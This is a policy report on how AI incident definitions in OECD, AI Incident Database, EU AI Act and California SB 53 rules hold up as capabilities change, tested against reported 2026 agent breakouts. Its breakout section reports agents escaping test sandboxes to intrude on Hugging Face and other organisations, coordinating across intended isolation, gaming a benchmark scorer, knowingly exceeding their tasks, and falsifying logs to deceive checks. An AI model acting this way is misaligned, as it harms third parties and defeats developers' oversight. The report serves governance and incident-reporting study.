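# Keeping AI incident definitions valid as model capabilities change

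## What an AI incident definition does and which ones are in force

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system harms people, property or the environment, or comes close to doing so. Governments, companies and independent researchers collect reports of these events to investigate them and prevent repeats, as aviation authorities have long done with crashes and cockpit fires. An incident definition sets out in writing which events count. It therefore determines which events a company must report, which ones enter the statistics and which ones never reach investigators.

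*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A year later, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that laws and databases still used the term inconsistently. The disagreement began to matter more in 2026, when AI agents (systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through tools, with little step-by-step human direction) left their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers, and the reporting laws did not clearly cover what had happened. Whoever maintains a definition therefore has to notice when it no longer fits and revise it without making the records already kept under it unusable.

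### The parts of a definition

A full definition has six parts, though drafters often leave one or two of them unwritten. Suppose that a hospital's AI triage tool ranks a patient too low, and the patient gets worse while waiting. The *systems covered* determine whether the tool is in scope. California's law covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so it would almost certainly exclude a triage tool. The *event* is what has to happen, which might be a malfunction, any use of the system, or some behaviour of the model itself. The *causal link* is how closely the tool has to be tied to the harm. The tool may have to be the main cause, or it may be enough that the harm would not have happened in the same way without it.

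The *outcome threshold* is the least severe outcome that qualifies: death, serious injury, any injury, or no injury but a real chance of one. *Exclusions* remove events that would otherwise qualify, such as errors during testing. The *counting unit* determines whether forty patients misranked by the same fault on the same night count as one incident or forty.

The trigger is whichever part of the definition makes an event reportable once it is met. In most current laws the trigger is the outcome threshold, so no one has to report an event until someone has been hurt or something has broken.

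### What people want the reports for

How broad a definition should be depends on its use, and the uses conflict. A definition that carries a legal duty tends to be narrow. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Its lawyers must be able to tell from the facts at hand whether an event qualifies, and the state must be able to prove it. Death and bodily injury are fairly easy to establish, but worrying behaviour is not.

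Emergency responders want a report early, on suspicion, even if half of it later proves wrong. Drafters can partly meet this need without widening the definition. The EU lets companies send an incomplete report first and a full one afterwards, and California lets them amend a report once they know more.

A broad definition also helps people learn from incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that in aviation, a small cockpit fire is an "incident" if the crew quickly puts it out and an "accident" if it burns them. An investigator can learn much the same from either, but the extinguished fire does less harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists uses of incident reporting that include preventing repeats, revealing novel risks, checking whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurers. Novel risks are especially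 hard to capture with a narrow definition, because a list of known harms is likely to miss unknown ones.

Statisticians can use a narrow or broad definition, as long as an event that counts this year would also have counted last year.

One definition usually has to serve several of these purposes at once. California's Office of Emergency Services uses the same definition for the urgent reports it receives and for its anonymised annual summaries, which begin in January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* lists the aims of the Commission's rules as early detection, accountability, quick action and public trust. A single threshold may not suit all four.

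### Measuring whether a definition is valid

In this report, a definition is valid to the extent that the events it covers are the ones its purpose requires, whether or not it has legal force. The same wording can be valid for assigning liability but nearly useless for early warning.

Epidemiologists have standard measures for this kind of fit, and they carry over without much trouble. Sort every event into one of four groups:

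- *a*: it ought to count, and the definition catches it
- *b*: it ought not to count, but the definition catches it
- *c*: it ought to count, but the definition misses it
- *d*: it ought not to count, and the definition leaves it out

Then:

Sensitivity = *a* / (*a* + *c*), the share of events that ought to count which the definition catches.

Specificity = *d* / (*b* + *d*), the share of events that ought not to count which the definition leaves out.

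Positive predictive value = *a* / (*a* + *b*), the share of caught events that ought to count.

A hypothetical company logs 100 unusual events in a year, 10 of which should count as incidents. Its definition covers 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. Sensitivity is 8/10, or 80%, and specificity is 81/90, or 90%. Positive predictive value is 8/17, about 47%, so slightly more than half the events it flags are false alarms. If the company narrowed the definition to events in which someone was injured, it might cover 3 of the 10 incidents and none of the other events. Specificity and positive predictive value would then both rise to 100%, but sensitivity would drop to 30%.

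The narrow definition looks flawless to anyone who reads only the reports, which is a practical problem because the reports are often the only data available. They are enough to calculate positive predictive value, given some judgement about which events belonged in them. Sensitivity also requires knowledge of the events that nobody reported. Specificity requires a count of all the uneventful failures, which has no natural limit for a system with millions of users. No outside authority settles which events should count, and people with different purposes will sort the same 100 events differently. Sidhu and colleagues list the validation of new definitions among the field's open problems.

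### How validity lapses while the text stays the same

A definition can lose its fit even if no one changes it, most obviously when new phenomena appear. Suppose the company above has the same year again, with the original definition, but its agents also start doing something the drafters never imagined, which produces 10 more events that ought to count. The definition catches none of them, so sensitivity falls from 80% to 40% (8/20), while the positive predictive value stays at 47%. The company would not be able to detect this drop in sensitivity from the incoming reports.

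Sidhu and colleagues draw a parallel with a classification scheme that sorts incidents by AI method. If it had been designed before the transformer (the neural network design behind current language models), it would now put most incidents under "other". A large "other" category shows that a scheme is out of date, but events that fit no clause of a reporting law leave no similar sign. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, had such a sign because it accepts submissions from outside. Two years after its launch, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described a backlog of submissions that did not meet the database's criteria. The paper traced the backlog to what it called an "eventy" definition, which counted a risk only if it had been realised in some event.

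Detection also changes, so a company that improves its monitoring will log more incidents under the same definition even if its systems fail no more often. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so monitoring has plenty of room to improve. Public counts also vary with how incidents are found. The OECD's monitor finds them in reputable news media, so its totals depend partly on what editors think is worth printing.

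Finally, the systems in use change. If the company puts its agents into many low-stakes products, it might log 1,000 odd events in a year, of which still only 10 should count as incidents. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the definition now catches 8 of the 10 and 99 of the other 990. Positive predictive value falls from 47% to about 7%, and investigators spend most of their time on events that should not count. A scope clause can also become outdated. A threshold of computing power that picks out the most capable models today may later miss capable models that developers have trained with less computing power. California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed.

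### The OECD and AI Incident Database definitions

The widest definitions in use carry no legal duty. Perset, Aranda and Rispal, in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), set out the one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) offers to governments as a common reference. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a run of events in which someone's development or use of an AI system, or the system's malfunction, leads "directly or indirectly" to at least one of these harms:

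- (a) injury to a person or group, or harm to their health
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, labour rights or intellectual property
- (d) damage to the environment, to property or to communities

The OECD defines an AI hazard in the same words, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead" to such a harm. It therefore classes a near miss, an event that could have caused the harm but did not, as a hazard and not an incident. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses both terms. The OECD leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

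The definition sets no minimum severity. A bruise counts as an injury, and the word "indirectly" allows a chain of causes of any length. The definition therefore misses few incidents, but it would be unworkable as a legal duty, which is presumably why legislators who borrowed its four headings added qualifiers to them.

The AI Incident Database, by contrast, counts near misses as incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system "is implicated". "Alleged" means that the editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. Editors decide whether an AI system is "implicated" with a but-for test, asking whether this particular harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system.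 The system need not be the sole or dominant cause.

Near harm is a chain of events that could readily have led to harm but was stopped by something outside the system. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. It usually isn't if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. This rule excludes many trivial cases, but it also makes the recording of a dangerous movement depend on what stopped it, so readers cannot use the database to learn how often safeguards are triggered.

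The threshold of harm is low. An unjustified account suspension or a court filing that someone had to correct can qualify, but ordinary annoyance and routine downtime do not. The guide also presumptively excludes some events, including model errors that stay inside testing and proof-of-concept attacks that cause no harm and no credible near harm. Editors generally record these as "issues", the database's term for harm that has yet to occur or be detected, or leave them out. They may depart from any of these rules where applying it strictly would make a record less accurate. The current guide, version 2, is dated 1 October 2026 and revises an earlier version.

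### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a narrower term, the "serious incident", in Article 3(49). It is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- (a) a person dies or suffers serious harm to health
- (b) critical infrastructure suffers a "serious and irreversible disruption"
- (c) someone infringes obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
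- (d) property or the environment suffers serious harm

The definition resembles the OECD's list, with several changes. Harm must be serious, and disruption must be both serious and irreversible, so a power cut repaired the same day might not qualify. Only the fundamental rights clause has no severity requirement. The definition omits harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights, and it excludes near misses. It also uses the word "incident", which, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, neither the EU nor the American states have defined in law.

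Two duties use this definition. One applies to providers of high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring (listed in the Act's Annex III) or in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers must report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred as soon as they establish a causal link to their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limit is 15 days from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. For a death, the limit is 10 days, and a suspected causal link is enough to trigger the duty.

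The shortest limit, two days, applies to disruption of critical infrastructure and to a "widespread infringement", a term the Act defines separately. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), quotes that definition as covering breaches of EU law that have harmed, or are "likely to harm", the collective interests of individuals, which leaves some room for harm that has not yet happened. Makers of medical devices, and providers already under equivalent EU reporting rules for their Annex III systems, need only report infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73.

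The Commission originally said the Article 73 reporting duty would begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set the requirements for them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The regulation did not postpone Article 73 by name, but only providers of high-risk systems owe these reports, so the duty applies to nobody until the classification does. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for incident reporting. Systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for those meant for public authorities. Under the amendment, if one company develops both a general-purpose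 model and the high-risk system built on it, the report will in most cases go to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority.

The other duty, in the European Union's *Article 55*, has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not change it. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, to report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The duty concerns models, but the definition of a serious incident refers to an incident or malfunctioning of an AI *system*. That wording fits a model that misbehaves inside its developer's own laboratory less well than a product that fails while a customer is using it.

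Article 55 has no deadlines in days. Those are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document on which providers may rely to demonstrate compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to an initial report within:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), whether by an outsider or by the model itself
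- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, mental or physical, and for the remaining outcomes in the Act

The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model played a causal role in the incident. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. The commitment covers the whole life of the model, including the time before release, whereas Article 73 applies to systems placed on the market. Signatories do not have to report a near miss on its own, but a report on a serious incident should include any related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses.

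The five-day category is the important addition, but its legal basis is uncertain. The four outcomes in Article 3(49) do not include cybersecurity breaches, and the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence over any competing reading. A company could therefore argue that a breach that caused no serious harm to property was not a serious incident, so no deadline applied. The Commission has stated in guidelines that serious incidents do include cybersecurity breaches (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026), but those guidelines are not binding.

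### California, New York and Illinois

California's term is "critical safety incident". The wording that counts is that of the enacted SB 53, since legislators narrowed the bill during drafting and some papers still quote earlier versions. It applies to frontier models, which the act defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, later fine-tuning included. Any one of four limbs is enough:

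1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm that follows when a "catastrophic risk" becomes real.
3. Death or physical injury that a "loss of control" of a frontier model has caused.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

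A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share value does not count as damage. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. On the natural reading, the catastrophic risk part of the incident definition applies only once harm reaches that scale.

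Stolen weights or a loss of control become reportable only when somebody has been physically hurt. An agent that escapes its developer's control and destroys $100 million worth of other people's data would seem to fall outside both of those clauses and the one on catastrophic risk. Only the deception clause requires no victim, and Sidhu and colleagues observe that it determines whether an event that precedes harm is reportable at all. The deception must be aimed at the developer, not at a user or another company, and the increase in catastrophic risk must be material. The clause also excludes behaviour in certain evaluations. The act does not define "loss of control", "deceptive techniques" or "evaluation", so developers must for now decide what these mean.

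The act's whistleblower provisions contain a second, wider definition that is easily confused with the first. Its clause on model weights also covers damage to or loss of property, and all its clauses apply to foundation models in general. This definition helps identify which employees are protected, but it does not create a duty to report.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use of the model, so events inside the company are covered. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

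The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's term and definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues. An earlier version tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage. Illinois's SB 315 also uses essentially the same definition as California, according to Fischer and Presta. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027 and shorten the reporting window to 72 hours.

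| Definition | Systems covered | Outcome required | Harm that has not happened | Time limit | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Any AI system | Any of four kinds of harm | Counts as a "hazard" | None | Voluntary |
| AI Incident Database | Any AI system | Harm beyond ordinary inconvenience | Counts if an outside factor prevented it | None | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk systems on the market | Four outcomes, mostly "serious" | Only a widespread infringement "likely to harm" | 2, 10 or 15 days | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
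| EU AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Same four outcomes | Does not count | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' models with systemic risk | Same four, with a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Supporting data only | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations | Death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm | Only deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | In force |
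| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Essentially as California | Essentially as California | Essentially as California | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |

The laws give very little guidance on what counts as one incident. Signatories of the EU code may include similar serious incidents in the report on the first one if they occur within the deadline for that report, which reduces paperwork but makes the total number of incidents less clear. The AI Incident Database has by far the most developed rule. Atherton and McGregor separate the report, which is a source document, from the incident, which is the event, so ten articles and a lawsuit about one crash count as one incident. A distinct event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms is a "variant" of the earlier one, and a coordinated campaign may have its own record alongside records for its separate parts. These rules don't fully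 settle how to count incidents when one model fails in the same way across many separate deployments, a question Sidhu and colleagues also leave open. California's Office of Emergency Services will need an answer before it can publish meaningful annual totals.

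## How the 2026 agent breakouts fared under the definitions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented breakout so far (an event in which an agent acts outside the environment or permissions it was given). Several more had become public by October. None of these breakouts clearly met California's reporting threshold, and commentators disagree about whether EU law required a report on the Hugging Face intrusion.

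### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) explains that it ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, in order to estimate the most they could do. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and others on a more capable prototype meant only for internal research. The agents had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's network, reached a machine that was online, and from there broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

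The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI also found that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the other two.

Both companies say they detected the activity. Hugging Face's security team stopped it on their own systems and had begun containment before OpenAI got in touch, while OpenAI says its own security team had noticed anomalous activity internally. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July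 that its models were responsible. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

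About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark, so they looked for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's first statement had described the attack as an attempt to get the benchmark's solutions. METR also found written reasoning in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway.

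The finding that matters most for the reporting laws is that some agents falsified their logs. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. The agents expected the scorer to read the logs and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way, so they researched how to alter or delete the logs. As far as METR could tell, the scorer made no such check.

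OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, but the researchers looked almost entirely at the last week. They agreed to leave out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how OpenAI had conducted its investigation, and its plans to fix the problems. Mission Local adds that they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

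OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that it disclosed in the report any redaction important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted API credits and used roughly $400,000 worth. It relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though it says they are often unreliable. It also acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in when making some judgement calls in drafting.

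This is good evidence about what the agents did that week, but it includes almost nothing about what OpenAI knew and when. Anyone checking compliance needs that information, because the deadline in California's SB 53 starts when the developer discovers the incident.

### The three Californian clauses that require harm

On 10 August, two committees of the California Assembly questioned Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives reports under SB 53. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he answered that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", but did not go through the definition clause by clause. He said that the public knew about the recent incidents because companies had disclosed them voluntarily, and that his office was still evaluating the thresholds.

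Three of the definition's four clauses require that someone was harmed, and his answer looks right for those. The clause on model weights does not apply, because no public account describes the agents gaining access to a frontier model's weights or mentions an injury.

The act's clause on catastrophic risk comes close to covering the breakouts. Two of the kinds of model conduct the act lists seem to fit: carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. Snow told the legislators that no human had directed the intrusions. But the damage was too small to qualify, since no account puts it anywhere near $1 billion.

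The agents' behaviour also fits most ordinary meanings of "loss of control", a situation in which the people responsible for an AI system cannot reliably direct, correct or stop it. John Lindsay, who represented OpenAI at the hearing, said that the term had technical and legal meanings and declined to classify the incident until the investigation was over. The incident falls outside the clause under either classification, because the clause covers loss of control only if it causes death or physical injury.

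Legislators seemed unsure what their own law required. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said that a loss of control had to threaten 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, to count. Those figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk, but a loss of control counts if it injures one person. The background paper for the hearing summarised the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out the deception clause, which was the only one that might have applied.

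### The deception clause

The deception clause covers attempts to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only when the deception occurs "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". It excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". METR published its findings on the falsified logs sixteen days after Snow testified, so his answer can't be treated as a judgment on that evidence.

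The law's exclusion for evaluations appears only in its deception clause. It covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior," which most naturally refers to deceiving the developer. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so KQED read the exclusion too broadly when it took the law to expressly exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

A test from April was designed to elicit an escape. According to KQED, a researcher challenged an early Mythos model, made by Anthropic, to get out of a sealed-off system and send a message from outside, and it did. By contrast, nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to falsify their logs. OpenAI could argue that it had told the models to exploit software with the usual safeguards off, and that tampering with records is another kind of exploit. But that reading of "designed to elicit" is very broad, since it would excuse almost any misconduct during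 a hacking test.

It is harder to say whom the agents were deceiving. They were trying to fool an automated benchmark scorer, which is not obviously one of the developer's "controls" or part of its "monitoring". If the clause requires the deception to be aimed at oversight of the model, the falsified entries may fall outside it. But OpenAI was running the scorer, and its safety staff would have to read the same transcripts to find out what the agents did. A false entry would mislead them as easily as the scorer. The act does not specify whether the aim or the effect of the deception counts.

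The risk condition is probably the biggest obstacle. The act defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", and the deception must demonstrate a material increase in that risk. The act sets no baseline for the increase, which could be measured against the previous model, the developer's last risk assessment, or what the developer believed about this model the day before.

The phrase "in a manner that" also seems to tie the risk to the deception itself. The episode as a whole is alarming because hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on another company over several days, but the falsified entries were few and small and were meant to pass a test. A developer could decide that the entries demonstrated little risk if it considered them alone, but could reasonably conclude the opposite if it considered them together with the attack.

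There is a case for some such condition, because models can mislead a developer in minor ways, and a clause that covered every instance could send Cal OES more reports than it could review. But the condition requires a developer to judge how dangerous its own model is before it knows whether it has to report, and two honest companies could reach different answers from the same logs.

On the public evidence, the evaluation exclusion probably does not protect OpenAI, but OpenAI can reasonably argue that it owed no report under the risk condition. Cal OES has not publicly addressed the point. After METR's findings came out, a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That describes the law's purpose fairly, but it does not settle whether falsified logs count as deception of the developer. In late November, a month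 after the California Assembly's *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*, Fischer and Presta still concluded that no breakout had clearly met the definition.

### The EU definition

OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, but there are two separate reasons to doubt that it was required to.

The first is the outcome. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to health, and a platform for sharing models would be hard to classify as critical infrastructure. That leaves fundamental rights and property. The clause on fundamental rights has no severity requirement, so a breach of data protection law might be enough if the agents read Hugging Face users' personal data. Lindsay testified that OpenAI had found no evidence of "broad" access to Hugging Face customer data, which does not rule out narrower access.

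For property, the AI Act requires "serious harm", but many of the definition's terms are undefined or vaguely described (DLA Piper, 2025). A regulator might count the compromise of a company's servers as harm to property, or might require something closer to physical damage.

The Commission's non-binding guidelines are simpler to apply because they count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and a break-in to production systems is clearly such a breach.

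The other doubt is whether the Act covers a model that its developer never released. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The duty to report serious incidents would then begin only when a company first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU. OpenAI's technical report states that the model that primarily drove the incident was an internal prototype not intended for release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that such models may still fall under the Act.

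The dispute matters less here because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly available. If the next breakout involves only unreleased models, the dispute could determine whether that breakout counts as an incident.

Commentators disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI's report. Hennis (2026) doubts that it did in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) state in the subtitle of *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable, though future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably would not cover the attack because it led to none of the listed outcomes. On this point they link to Bastians and Herbosch, whose subtitle contradicts them, so the link should not count as further support for their view.

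Under the Act's four outcomes alone, those who doubt that the breakouts had to be reported have the better argument, unless it emerges that the agents read personal data. The Commission's guidelines make the case for a duty to report much stronger. A company in doubt also has little reason not to report, because the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

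The AI Office has pursued the matter while the legal question remains open. It has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August. According to Huxiu, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed on 29 August that the Office had sent formal requests for information to developers of the most advanced models. Huxiu names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among more than 30 recipients and says the first request reportedly concerned systemic risk.

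Fischer and Presta report that the Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. In late November, Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Even a clear duty to report would not have produced an account like METR's. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

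### The other breakouts

OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 logs from its own cybersecurity tests, where it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told California legislators that Claude had not broken out of a sandbox. An outside evaluator had left an internet connection open, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, and the real organisations had names very similar to those in the exercise. A definition that requires an escape would therefore miss all three incidents. Guru also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, which would put its actions outside SB 53 no matter how much harm they did.

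Google's case was similar. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, using credentials that it treated as within the scope of the exercise. Fischer and Presta add that an outside lab ran the test and that Google told the public only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that involved no hacking. Anthropic had given a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it instead, submitting 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August.

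In a further case, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general enquiries inbox. It later apologised for this. KQED also reports that on 20 July, the day before the Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a pre-release model after it left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

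| Case | When it happened (2026) | Harm | How it became known | Delay | Did any law clearly require a report? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Breach of production systems, access to four accounts elsewhere | Hugging Face announced it, then OpenAI | 3 days (Hugging Face) and 8 days (OpenAI) after the activity ended | No; disputed in the EU | OpenAI, KQED |
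| OpenAI: German website | May | Agents hijacked the site | Reuters reported it in September | About four months | No | Mission Local |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | Unclear | Breach of a government portal | OpenAI emailed the Australian government | One month from discovery | No | Fischer and Presta |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Before 30 July | Unauthorised access to their infrastructure | Anthropic reviewed its logs and disclosed the results on 30 July | Unclear | No | California Assembly, CalMatters |
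| Anthropic: US visa forms | May and August | 20 incomplete applications, none processed | Anthropic told the government, and the public in October | Two to five months to public disclosure | No | Hoefer |
| Google: three companies | Unclear | Unauthorised access to their systems | Google made a statement on 18 September after a press enquiry | Nearly two months | No | Soares, Fischer and Presta |
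| Meta | Before 10 August | Unauthorised access to outside production systems | Meta disclosed it | Unclear | No | CalMatters, Mission Local |

If a definition is meant to give early warning, it should cover all seven cases in the table. California's definition clearly covered none of them, so its sensitivity on this small set is zero. If the definition is meant only to alert the state to deaths and disasters, covering none of them could be correct, since the accounts of these cases include no injuries. The OECD's voluntary definition would cover most of the intrusions if unauthorised access counts as harm to property. The visa forms are harder to classify under any definition based on harm, because they seem to have taken up little more than some clerical time.

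The set is almost certainly incomplete because it includes only cases that a victim noticed, a journalist uncovered or a developer chose to disclose. Anthropic found three of its own cases only because another company's announcement prompted it to look. The shortest known delay before disclosure was in the case where the victim detected the intrusion itself. When the public depended on the developer to disclose a case, it usually took months.

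No public account of these cases describes self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a place its developer has not authorised. OpenAI's July statement and its updates do not mention copying weights. METR's report is weaker evidence on this point because it did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, where the company's model weights would presumably have been easiest to reach.

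## How disease surveillance revises its case definitions

Public health agencies have been revising definitions of this kind for decades, and they have often published how each change affected their counts. Their case definitions are the criteria for deciding whether a person counts as a case of a disease for surveillance. Surveillance is the routine counting of disease across a population to see where it is spreading and whether measures against it are working. Epidemiologists have had to deal with diseases that fit no existing category, mild cases that nobody reports, and counts that double because someone changed a definition's wording.

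### How a case definition works

Most case definitions combine three kinds of evidence. Clinical criteria cover symptoms and signs, such as fever or pneumonia on a chest image. Laboratory criteria cover test results. Exposure criteria cover where the person has been and whom they have met. The definition states which combinations are enough to count someone as a case.

China's first national definition of COVID-19, issued on 15 January 2020, combined epidemiological, clinical and laboratory criteria. *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that a suspected case needed a link to Wuhan or one of its wet markets, plus four clinical signs of viral pneumonia. To be confirmed, a case also needed full genome sequencing of a respiratory sample to show a close match to the new virus.

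"Suspected" and "confirmed" are evidence tiers, which show how well a case meets the criteria. US health departments sort reports of Lyme disease into confirmed, probable, suspect and "not a case", as EPA's *Technical Documentation* (2024) describes. Doctors and other providers send in the information, and health department staff classify the cases. Tiers let an agency investigate a suspected case immediately without adding it to the confirmed total, then upgrade or discard it when the laboratory result arrives.

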